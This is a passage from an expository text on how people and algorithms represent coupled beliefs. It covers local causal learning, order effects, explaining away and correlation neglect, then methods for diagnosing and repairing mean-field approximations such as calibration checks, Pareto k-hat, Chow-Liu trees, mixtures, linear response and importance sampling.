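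Local judgment can also be efficient. According to *Less is more* (2025), people who attended mainly to what happened during their own interventions ignored almost half of the data but were about as accurate as if they had used all of it. People with accurate expectations about the variables were less likely to mistake an indirect link for a direct one.

Some comparisons favour local models less clearly. Wellen and Danks (2012), in *Learning Causal Structure through Local Prediction-error Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which participants sent 100 messages to one of four computers and watched which others passed them on. Their local model explained 47 per cent of the variance in the links people endorsed, compared with 23 per cent for a Bayesian model. But the Bayesian model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's answers (0.97, compared with 0.74 for the local model).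 The Bayesian model was therefore better at predicting which links people would favour, but worse at predicting how many people would endorse them.

### One complete hypothesis, edited locally

Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, propose that people keep one complete diagram and repair it a piece at a time. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, using the rest of the ship as support whenever they replace a beam. In the model, the learner:

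1. keeps one diagram, along with the evidence seen since the diagram last changed;
2. after each new observation, reconsiders one arrow at a time, treating the rest of the diagram as correct;
3. stops after a few such steps and adopts the result, forgetting the stored evidence if the diagram has changed.

This resembles a single-component update, but the learner holds the other components at their values in the current hypothesis instead of at a fixed default, so explaining away still works. Someone who believes that only rule A holds, and then sees E, would add rule B with probability 0.2, which is correct given A. The single-component update would give B a probability of 0.692 whatever the learner believed about A.

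A learner that keeps a single hypothesis also differs from one with a factored belief. With a factored belief, the learner can represent that A and B each have probability 0.464, but not that they are competing explanations. A learner with a single hypothesis has a consistent explanation, such as "A only", but no record that "B only" was just as likely.

Bramley and colleagues tested the model on 370 people, 139 of them from Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink's *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*. Participants saw on-screen devices with three or four components. In each test, they could fix each component on or off or leave it free, and afterwards they drew their best guess at the arrows between the components.

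The 120 people in the second group changed an average of 0.92 arrows between successive guesses about three-component devices. A learner who drew each guess afresh from the exact posterior would have changed 1.47. With four components, people changed 1.69 arrows and the learner would have changed 2.94. Of the 111 students in the third group, 17 added the extra link to a chain. When the chain came up again, 11 added it, but only one student made the mistake both times.

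The table compares models of how participants revised their guesses. The misfit score (the Bayesian information criterion) penalises poor predictions and adjustable parameters, so lower is better.

| Model | Total misfit | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| One diagram, edited locally | 93,381 | 85 |
| Each link judged by itself | 94,326 | 80 |
| Keep the diagram until something surprising happens, then draw a new one from the exact posterior | 97,643 | 102 |
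| Random local edits | 101,837 | 70 |
| Exact Bayesian learning | about 120,700 | Fewer than 30 |

Local editing has the best total, but no model describes most people. When Bramley and colleagues simulated local editors and fitted the models to them, the fitting procedure often misclassified them as random editors, so the 85 may be an underestimate. The model in the second row is closest to the single-component update. When the learner switches a component on, this model adds an arrow from it to each component that then comes on, and removes any arrow from it to a component that stays off.

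### Order effects and locally Bayesian learning

The order of the evidence affects people's judgments, but it wouldn't affect those of an exact learner whose hypotheses are about fixed facts. Suppose a trainee doctor sees patients with a fever and a rash, who all have disease 1, and then an equal number with a fever and a cough, who all have disease 2. Because the diseases are equally common, an exact learner has no reason to favour either one for a patient with only a fever, or for one with a rash and a cough. People tend to choose disease 1 for the fever alone and disease 2 for the rash and cough. This effect is called *highlighting*. Kruschke (2009) presented a standard experiment that equalises how often the early and late outcomes occur, so that differences in frequency can't explain the effect.

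Kruschke proposed *locally Bayesian learning* in 2006 to explain such effects. It divides the learner into two modules. The lower module learns which cues to attend to, and the upper module learns what the attended cues predict. Each module applies Bayes' rule to its own hypotheses but receives only a summary from the other. With three cues and one outcome, the lower module has 512 hypotheses and the upper has 27, so the learner stores 539 hypotheses instead of 13,824 combinations.

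The lower module sends the upper module the average predicted attention to each cue. Once the outcome is known, the upper module sends back the single pattern of attention that would have made that outcome most likely. By the time the coughing patients arrive, fever already predicts disease 1, so the best pattern is to attend to the cough and ignore the fever. Fever therefore stays linked to disease 1, and the cough becomes strongly linked to disease 2.

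Sanborn and Silva (2013), in *Constraining Bridges Between Levels of Analysis*, asked whether these messages approximate full Bayesian inference in any principled sense. They couldn't find a measure of divergence that the messages minimise. They therefore kept the two modules but required the stored belief after each trial to be the product closest to the updated joint belief in the forward KL divergence. This is projection with two large components. If U is a hypothesis of the upper module, L one of the lower module, x the cues, t the outcome and y a pattern of attention, the upper module's update is

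$$P(U \mid x,t) \;\propto\; P(U)\sum_y P(t \mid U,y)\,m(y), \qquad m(y)=\sum_L P(y \mid L,x)\,P(L)$$

The message m(y) is a probability distribution over patterns of attention, whereas Kruschke's version passes only an average. The message in the other direction gives the probability of the outcome under each pattern.

This version also produces highlighting, without sudden shifts of attention. Some trials couple the two modules' hypotheses about a cue and others don't, and projection makes larger errors when the coupling trials come first. Trials with a fever and a rash couple the hypotheses about the rash but not those about the cough, and later trials couple only those about the cough, so the rash and the cough end up with different marginals.

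Sanborn and Silva's version also does better than Kruschke's original on a problem that people and animals can solve, in which either of two cues alone predicts an outcome but the two together don't. After seven rounds of training, Kruschke's original still makes nearly the same prediction for one cue as for both, while Sanborn and Silva's version learns the difference, as exact learning does.

### Reinterpreting earlier evidence

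The other order effect that Kruschke wanted to explain is a more direct test of whether people store coupling. If two lights together predict food, and one of them also predicts food by itself, people give less credit to the other light, which is called *blocking*. In *forward* blocking, they see the single light first. In *backward* blocking, they see it afterwards, so they have to reinterpret the earlier evidence.

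The running example has the same structure, with E in place of the two lights and the neighbour's full tree in place of the single light. Exact updating lowers A from 0.464 to 0.256 whichever sighting comes first. Projection onto separate rules does so only if the full tree comes first, so it produces forward blocking but no backward blocking.

People fall between the two. Backward blocking occurs but is weaker and less reliable than forward blocking. Sanborn and Silva cite a 2007 experiment in which the difference was 10 to 20 per cent of the rating scale.

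A fully factored belief about the cues therefore loses too much information. Daw, Courville and Dayan found this in 2008 with a different model of learning. Factoring produced highlighting but eliminated backward blocking, so they had to mix the factored belief with the full one to get both effects. Sanborn and Silva's model produces both because its upper module keeps a joint distribution over what all the cues predict. It discards only the coupling between attention and prediction, so the two lights can still compete.

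### Too little explaining away

Researchers have also tested explaining away directly. They describe two independent causes of an effect, say that the effect has occurred, and ask people how likely one cause is before and after they learn that the other is present. In the running example, the correct answers for B are 0.464 before and 0.2 after, while a product of marginals gives 0.464 both times.

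Rottman and Hastie (2015) note in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* that people don't explain away enough, but that experimenters had rarely tested this after letting people observe how the variables vary together. In a longer paper the following year, they still found failures of explaining away after participants had observed the variables in a series of cases. How far people fall short varies between experiments.

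The *Markov violations* in the title are evidence against a factored belief, although the previous finding looks like a sign of one. If y is the only cause of both x and z, then learning about x should not change the estimate of z for someone who already knows that y is present. Yet people tend to give z a higher probability when x is present. Rottman and Hastie found average differences of 0.19 and 0.13 in two studies, and Rehder and Waldmann (2017) found 0.06 in one condition and 0.15 in another. Some judgments in other experiments show no difference. A learner who treated x and z as independent given y would never make this mistake. People err towards a positive association in both tasks, so an explanation that covers both is more convincing than one that only removes coupling.

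Rehder and Waldmann suggest that people have a general tendency to think that the presence of one variable makes the others more likely. They found that participants made larger errors when given only a description of the causal relations than when shown data.

Another candidate is the *mutation sampler*, the subject of *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025), a model in which people imagine a series of concrete cases. They start from a case where everything is present or everything is absent, then change one variable at a time. A long enough series gives correct answers, but a short one contains too many cases like the starting points. Suppose a tenth of the imagined cases are still at the starting points, split evenly between the two. In the running example, the probability of B then falls from 0.531 after E to 0.389 after A is confirmed, a drop of 0.14 instead of 0.26.

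People may also doubt the experimenter's description. Suppose a participant suspects that the two causes tend to occur together and gives "both" a prior probability of 0.08 instead of 0.04, leaving each marginal at 0.2. Confirming A should then lower the probability of B only from 0.506 to 0.4. A participant who made this smaller adjustment would be reasoning correctly from a different prior.

### Related evidence is a different problem

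Economists study a mistake called *correlation neglect*, which sounds similar but is about treating correlated observations as independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown number from several messages. Suppose four independent sources report 20, 10, 10 and 10. The participant sees the 20 directly, but an intermediary averages each of the other reports with the 20 and passes on 15. Averaging the four messages gives 16.25, which counts the first source too heavily. A participant who works out the original reports and averages those gets 12.5.

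Enke and Zimmermann score each answer from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 among 47 who saw independent ones. The median for overlapping messages was still 0.65 with higher stakes, but zero in a simpler version of the task. Drawing participants' attention to the overlap had a large effect, so Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants could do the calculation but approached the problem wrongly.

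As with the two outings in the workshop example, the mistake is counting the same evidence twice. A single unknown number has no parts that could become coupled.

### What answers reveal about storage

People can store a belief in different ways and still give the same answers. The table shows what several learners would say in the running example. The last row assumes that each person holds a hypothesis drawn at random from the exact posterior and reconsiders B after learning A.

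| Learner | Probability of A after E | Probability of B after E, once A is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact joint belief | 0.464 | 0.200 |
| Product of marginals | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Single-component update | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| One hypothesis per person, averaged over many people | 0.464 | 0.200 |

Asking only about A would identify the single-component update but none of the others, and the follow-up question identifies the product of marginals. But no question about averages can distinguish the first row from the last, even though people in the last row store no probabilities. For example, in Bramley and colleagues' study, participants' final diagrams resembled the exact posterior on average, while individuals stuck to their previous guesses.

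Bramley and colleagues also asked the students how confident they were in each arrow. Confidence correlated at 0.17 with the arrow's marginal probability and at 0.20 with its probability given the rest of the student's diagram. The difference was not statistically significant, so these ratings don't show which probability people track. The students' predictions for the next test matched their current diagram better than they matched an average over all diagrams, but the effect was small.

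Memory also complicates the follow-up question. Someone who lowers B after learning A may have stored the coupling, or may have stored only the two marginals, remembered E and worked out the answer again. Rottman (2025), in *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, notes that people can control for alternative causes, but that the studies showing this present cases seconds apart, when people may still remember the individual cases. Someone comparing two medicines might instead see one case a day. Spacing the cases out makes it harder to rely on memory, so if people still lowered B after learning A, that would be better evidence that they store the coupling.

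## Detecting harmful coupling and repairing the belief

Psychologists have to infer how people store beliefs from the answers people give, but a programmer can compare a program's factored belief directly with an exact calculation. With 68 rules, the exact calculation is too large to run in full, so each practical check covers only part of the problem.

### Comparing part of the belief with exact answers

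The simplest check is to pick a few components, list every combination of their values, and compute the exact posterior over those combinations. For twelve rules, this takes about seven minutes at a tenth of a second per likelihood. The result shows whether the marginals are right and how far each one moves when another rule is confirmed.

The learner's assumptions about the components it leaves out can also hide coupling. In the earlier example with the apple and the plums, B could explain either observation, and confirming A raises the probability of C from 0.323 to 0.464. Suppose the learner checks only A and C, and fixes B at "does not hold". Each observation then bears on only one of the two rules, so the check finds no coupling and gives both rules a probability of 0.692. A good subset therefore includes all the rules that could explain the same observations.

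Sampling can check every pair of components for coupling. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) moves from one joint hypothesis to another so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. From these samples the learner estimates the mutual information of each pair of components, which for a pair is the same as total correlation. Sixty-eight rules have 2,278 pairs, but most of the computation is in the sampling, which can be slow. Samples from the factored belief itself would be useless, because their components are independent by construction.

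Some apparent dependence will be due to chance. With 1,000 independent samples, two unrelated rules show about 0.0005 nats of dependence on average, and the largest of 2,278 such values would be about 0.006 nats. The 0.13 nats between A and B after one sighting of E would be well above that.

Pairwise estimates can miss some dependence, though. Suppose the newcomer knows only that an even number of three rules hold. Every pair of rules is then independent, but any two determine the third, and the total correlation is 0.69 nats. Pairwise estimates would also miss the weak ties among the 1,000 villages, which matter only when added together.

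### Testing calibration on simulated data

A learner can also test its method on problems where it knows the answer. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, give a procedure that works for yes/no components as well as continuous ones:

1. Draw a joint hypothesis from the prior and simulate observations from it.
2. Update on those observations, then draw a number of joint hypotheses from the resulting belief.
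3. Choose a *test quantity*, a number that depends on the hypothesis and possibly the data. Find where the true hypothesis ranks among the draws, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat many times. If the updates are exact, every rank is equally likely.

For a yes/no quantity, this means checking whether statements that the learner gives probability q are true a fraction q of the time. The check requires one complete run of the learner for each simulated data set, often hundreds or thousands of runs in total.

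The errors that the test can detect depend on the test quantity. After one sighting of E, the product of marginals passes any test of A or B alone, because both marginals are exact. It fails a test of whether both rules hold, because it gives this a probability of 0.215, while the proportion among simulated groups that produce E is only 0.093. With 68 rules, nobody would know in advance which combinations to test. Modrák and colleagues recommend using the joint likelihood of the data as a test quantity. This also works here, because the likelihood of E is high if at least one rule holds, and the product gives that a probability of 0.713 when the true value is 0.835.

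In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) use a weaker version of the check for learners who need only a good central estimate. They test whether the ranks are symmetric, since asymmetry indicates bias. In a regression with 100 coefficients, the mean-field ranks for the two coefficients they plotted were symmetric but clustered at both ends, so the estimates were right on average but their intervals were too narrow.

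A method can be well calibrated on average and still fail on the data at hand. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests calibration conditional on the real observations. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes drawing hypotheses from the current belief, simulating new observations from each, updating on the real and simulated observations together, and then testing the result against the hypotheses drawn.

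A learner who uses projection can pass this test even if its belief is wrong. The test assumes the stored product is correct, and one further projection from a product always gives the right marginals, so the test can't reveal coupling that the learner has already discarded.

*Posterior predictive checks* also use the real data. The learner simulates observations from its current belief and checks whether the real ones look typical. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), a failure can mean either inaccurate inference or a model that can't produce the data, and passing doesn't validate the belief. After ten sightings of E, projection gives "both" a probability of 0.802 when the true value is 0.111. This belief would still pass the check, because "both" predicts E exactly as well as "A only" does.

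### The importance-sampling diagnostic

Yao and colleagues' main diagnostic assesses the whole joint belief for one real data set. The learner draws joint hypotheses h from its factored belief q and computes a ratio for each:

$$r(h) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{q(h)}$$

If q were exact, every ratio would be the same, but if q is too narrow, a few draws have very large ratios. The learner fits a *generalised Pareto distribution*, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios (about 95 out of 1,000) and reports the fitted shape parameter k̂, which is higher when the tail is heavier. Yao and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as good, values from 0.5 to 0.7 as usable, and values above 0.7 as a warning that the approximation is unreliable.

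The diagnostic requires computing the likelihood of the full data once per draw. It doesn't need the evidence P(D), because multiplying every ratio by a constant leaves k̂ unchanged. In the regression with 100 coefficients, k̂ was 0.61, but it rose to 4.4 when fitting stopped too early. For a model that classified 72 leukaemia samples using 7,129 features, k̂ was 9.8.

The draws come from q, so the diagnostic can't detect anything that q leaves out entirely. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80 per cent of its probability in one narrow peak and 20 per cent in another. A fit to either peak gives a constant ratio, so k = 0. The same thing happens after ten sightings of E if the mean-field fit has settled on A. Nearly every draw is "A and B" or "A only", with the same ratio for both, so the diagnostic doesn't show that "B only" is as likely as "A only". Starting the fit from several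 places would help expose this.

k̂ can also give false alarms, because a joint belief can be poor even when the quantities of interest are accurate, and k̂ tends to rise with the number of components. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), a study of distances to supernovae, did not find k̂ effective for judging its distance estimates. Computing k̂ for each marginal separately doesn't solve the problem, because it requires the true marginals, and Yao and colleagues found misleadingly low values for marginals that were too wide.

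### Redefining the components

The easiest repair is often to divide the hypothesis differently. Suppose one candidate rule requires cleaning the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty, and another when it is more than 40 per cent dirty. The first rule makes the second redundant, so, as with the fruit and apple rules, the newcomer can use one component with three values: no duty, a duty above 40 per cent, and a duty above 30 per cent.

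Replacing two yes/no rules with one three-valued component takes no extra storage. The rules need two probabilities, and so does the component, because its three probabilities must sum to 1. In general, m thresholds need m numbers either way. The prior also carries over. If each rule had an independent prior of 0.05, the three values get priors of 0.9025, 0.0475 and 0.05.

Rules that can hold in any combination are more expensive to merge. Treating A and B as one component with four values takes three numbers instead of two, and updates on E are then exact. But merging k yes/no rules takes 2^k − 1 numbers. For 68 rules in groups of equal size, the totals are:

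| Rules per group | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68 |
| 2 | 102 |
| 4 | 255 |
| 17 | 524,284 |
| 68 | About 3 × 10^20 |

Groups of two or four need few numbers, but a single group of the roughly 20 prohibitions that explain an untouched apple in the simulated commons would need over a million. If the newcomer assumes that at most one of the 20 is in force, one component with 21 values is enough.

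For continuous quantities, a change of variables can have the same effect. Yao and colleagues fitted a standard model of a teaching programme's effects in eight schools. The effects vary around a common mean by an unknown amount. If that amount is small, every school's effect must be close to the mean, so the effects are strongly coupled to it. Measuring each school's distance from the mean in units of that variation removed much of the coupling and lowered k̂ from 1.00 to 0.64. There is no general rule for finding such a change, but k̂ can help choose between candidates.

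### Keeping some of the dependence

When no redefinition removes the coupling, the learner can store part of it. One way is to group coupled variables, as Boyen and Koller do with traffic variables and Zhong and colleagues do with paired roles in their network model. But groups can't overlap. In the example with the apple and the plums, B is coupled to both A and C, so grouping B with one of them discards the coupling between B and the other.

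A tree of pairwise links handles this case. Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, which dates from 1968, showed how to find the best one:

1. Compute the mutual information I(i; j) of every pair of components.
2. Sort the pairs from the highest value to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, linking each pair unless the link would close a loop, until every component is connected.
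4. Choose any component as the root. Store its marginal, and store every other component's distribution given its neighbour on the path to the root.

The method works because the forward divergence splits neatly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{\text{tree}}) = \text{total correlation of } p \;-\; \sum_{\text{links}} I(i;j)$$

Each link therefore recovers its own mutual information, and the best tree has the highest sum. For the apple and the plums, A–B and B–C have 0.100 nats each and A–C has 0.021, so the algorithm keeps the first two links. The resulting tree is exact, including the coupling between A and C, which runs through B. A tree for 68 yes/no rules takes 135 numbers.

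Chow and Liu tested the method on about 19,000 handwritten numerals, each described by 96 yes/no measurements. The error rate was 0.90 per cent when they treated the measurements as independent, 0.83 per cent when they linked each measurement to the one before it, and 0.42 per cent with the best trees. Most of the improvement came from choosing which measurements to link.

Trees approximate the belief less well when several rules compete to explain one observation, because every pair of rules is then coupled. If any of three rules could explain E, each with prior probability 0.2, the total correlation is 0.154 nats, and the best tree fails to capture 0.081 of that. Estimating a tree also takes more samples when no tree is exact. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (Bhattacharyya, Price and Gayen, 2020) proves that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,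 getting within ε of the best tree for n components takes n/ε samples if the truth is a tree, but at least n²/ε² in general. For 68 rules and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 6,800 and 46 million samples.

In *Theory and computation for structured variational inference*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) study trees that minimise the reverse divergence. They prove the first guarantees for a *star*, a tree in which every other component is linked to one root. For posteriors that have a single peak and meet some further conditions, their error bound depends only on the ties among the non-root components, not on their ties to the root.

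A star can recover most of the variance that mean-field loses. For the fines in 100 villages, mean-field gave each village's fine a variance of 0.10 instead of 1. If one village serves as the root, Sheng and colleagues' formula for Gaussian posteriors gives that village's fine a variance of exactly 1 and each of the others 0.91. If the regional level is itself a component, using it as the root makes the star exact.

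The learner may not know in advance how much dependence to keep. In *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas*, Griesbauer, Rønneberg and colleagues (2026) add dependence between continuous quantities in stages. Their first tree links pairs directly, the second links pairs given one other quantity, and so on. The procedure stops when all the links in the latest tree are close to independence. They also prove that minimising the usual reverse KL divergence can't recover the right links in this kind of model, so they use a different divergence. The user still has to choose the order of the quantities, which determines the possible links.

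### Mixing several products

A mixture of products suits posteriors with rival explanations. After one sighting of E, the exact posterior is an equal mixture of these two products:

| | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 0.5 | 0.814 | 0.114 |
| Second product | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.814 |

The mixture gives "both" the correct probability, 0.814 × 0.114 = 0.093. If a resident confirms A, the weight of the first product rises to 0.877 and the probability of B falls to 0.2, so the mixture also reproduces explaining away. After three sightings the mixture is still exact, with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.111 replacing 0.814 and 0.114.

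For two rules, a mixture is wasteful because it takes five numbers, while the full joint belief takes only three. For 68 rules, the mixture takes 137 numbers.

*Approximating Posterior Distributions in Belief Networks using Mixtures* (Bishop, Lawrence and colleagues, 1997) shows that the ELBO of a mixture of products is the weighted average of the products' ELBOs, plus the mutual information between the hypothesis and the label of the product it came from. This mutual information is the benefit of using a mixture. It is largest when the products barely overlap, and with two products it can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the limit of many sightings of E, each mean-field solution has a divergence of 0.59 nats, and averaging the two solutions reduces this to 0.03.

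Bishop and colleagues found a more modest improvement on 5,000 small random networks, where the average relative error in the log evidence fell from 1.6 per cent with one product to 1.1 per cent with five. The mutual information is hard to compute for large problems, so they replaced it with a lower bound.

Later *boosting* methods, reviewed in *Fisher meets Feynman* (2025), build a mixture by adding one distribution at a time. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) uses k̂ to find the hidden variables that the current mixture describes badly, so that the next step can focus on them.

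### Recovering covariances from a fitted product

A learner can sometimes keep its mean-field belief and work out the missing dependence afterwards. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015), in *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes*, adapt a technique from physics. They tilt the posterior slightly in favour of higher values of one component and see how all the fitted means respond:

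$$p_t(\theta) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,e^{t\cdot\theta}$$

Here θ is the list of unknown quantities and t is the list of tilts. For the exact posterior, the rate at which the mean of component j changes with the tilt on component i equals the covariance of the two components. If the fitted means respond to the tilts as the true means would, the learner can get the covariances from the fitted means' rates of change.

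For a Gaussian posterior they do. Take the earlier example of two components with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, where mean-field gives each a variance of 0.19. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in the fitted means after a tilt of t on the first component. The mean-field equations are

$$d_1 = 0.19\,t + 0.9\,d_2, \qquad d_2 = 0.9\,d_1$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives d₁ = 0.19t + 0.81d₁, so d₁ = t and d₂ = 0.9t. The rates of change with respect to t are 1 and 0.9, which equal the true variance and covariance. The mean-field variance of 0.19 captures only the first component's direct response to the tilt. The remaining 0.81 comes from the first component moving the second, which moves the first again.

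In general, if V is the covariance matrix of the fitted belief and H contains the second derivatives of the expected log posterior with respect to the fitted means, the corrected covariance matrix is

$$\hat\Sigma = (I - VH)^{-1}V$$

The inverse is trivial to compute for 68 rules but can be slow for a model with many thousands of unknowns, unless most unknowns interact with only a few others. On simulated data from several models, Giordano and colleagues' corrected standard deviations nearly always matched those from MCMC. The exceptions were quantities whose fitted means were also wrong, and even there the correction helped. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) extends the method to other kinds of approximation.

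The correction works less well for A and B. After one sighting of E, it gives a covariance of −0.192, which has the right sign but is larger in magnitude than the true value of −0.122. It also gives each rule a variance of 0.352, but a yes/no quantity can't have a variance above 0.25. After many sightings, the fit gives A a probability near 1 and a slight tilt barely changes it, so the correction finds almost no coupling. Linear response describes only the area around one solution, so it can't reveal another.

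A learner who needs only wider intervals can use a simpler method, described in *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026). The method simulates many data sets from the prior, measures how far the true values fall from the estimates relative to the reported standard deviations, and widens the intervals to match. In a test on a posterior made three times too narrow, it widened the intervals by a factor of 3.08, and the adjusted 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 95.1 per cent of the time. But it adjusts one quantity at a time, doesn't recover correlations, and requires fitting the model to every simulated data set.

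### Using the factored belief only to propose hypotheses

*Importance sampling* is the repair that takes the most computation. The learner keeps the factored belief q, draws joint hypotheses from it, and weights each by the ratio r(h) from the diagnostic, so the exact prior and likelihood determine the final probabilities. With enough draws, the weighted sample gives the right answer to any question, including questions about combinations of parts, provided that q gives positive probability to every possible hypothesis.

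After one sighting of E, draws of "A only" and "B only" from the product of marginals get about three and a half times the weight of draws of "both". Even with these unequal weights, 1,000 weighted draws are about as informative as 805 draws from the exact posterior.

This efficiency falls quickly as components are added. If 68 rules form 34 separate pairs, each coupled like A and B, the pairs' efficiencies multiply, and 1,000 draws from q are equivalent to less than one exact draw, even though every marginal of q is right. A few draws then carry almost all the weight. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) proposes reducing the resulting error by replacing the largest weights with the values expected from the fitted Pareto distribution. In Yao and colleagues' tests, this always reduced the error of the mean-field estimates, but no estimate was reliable once k̂ exceeded 0.7.

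Proposals can also miss an important combination. After ten sightings of E, a mean-field fit that has settled on A proposes "B only" about once in 54 million draws, although its true probability is 0.44. A sample of ordinary size will contain no such draw, and reweighting the sample cannot add one. Drawing from both mean-field solutions avoids this problem. So does drawing from the product of the true marginals, which never rules out a possible hypothesis.

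Better proposals usually help more than extra draws. If the learner in the example with 34 pairs stores each pair as one component with four values, the factored belief is exact again and every draw has the same weight. This requires storing 34 additional numbers.
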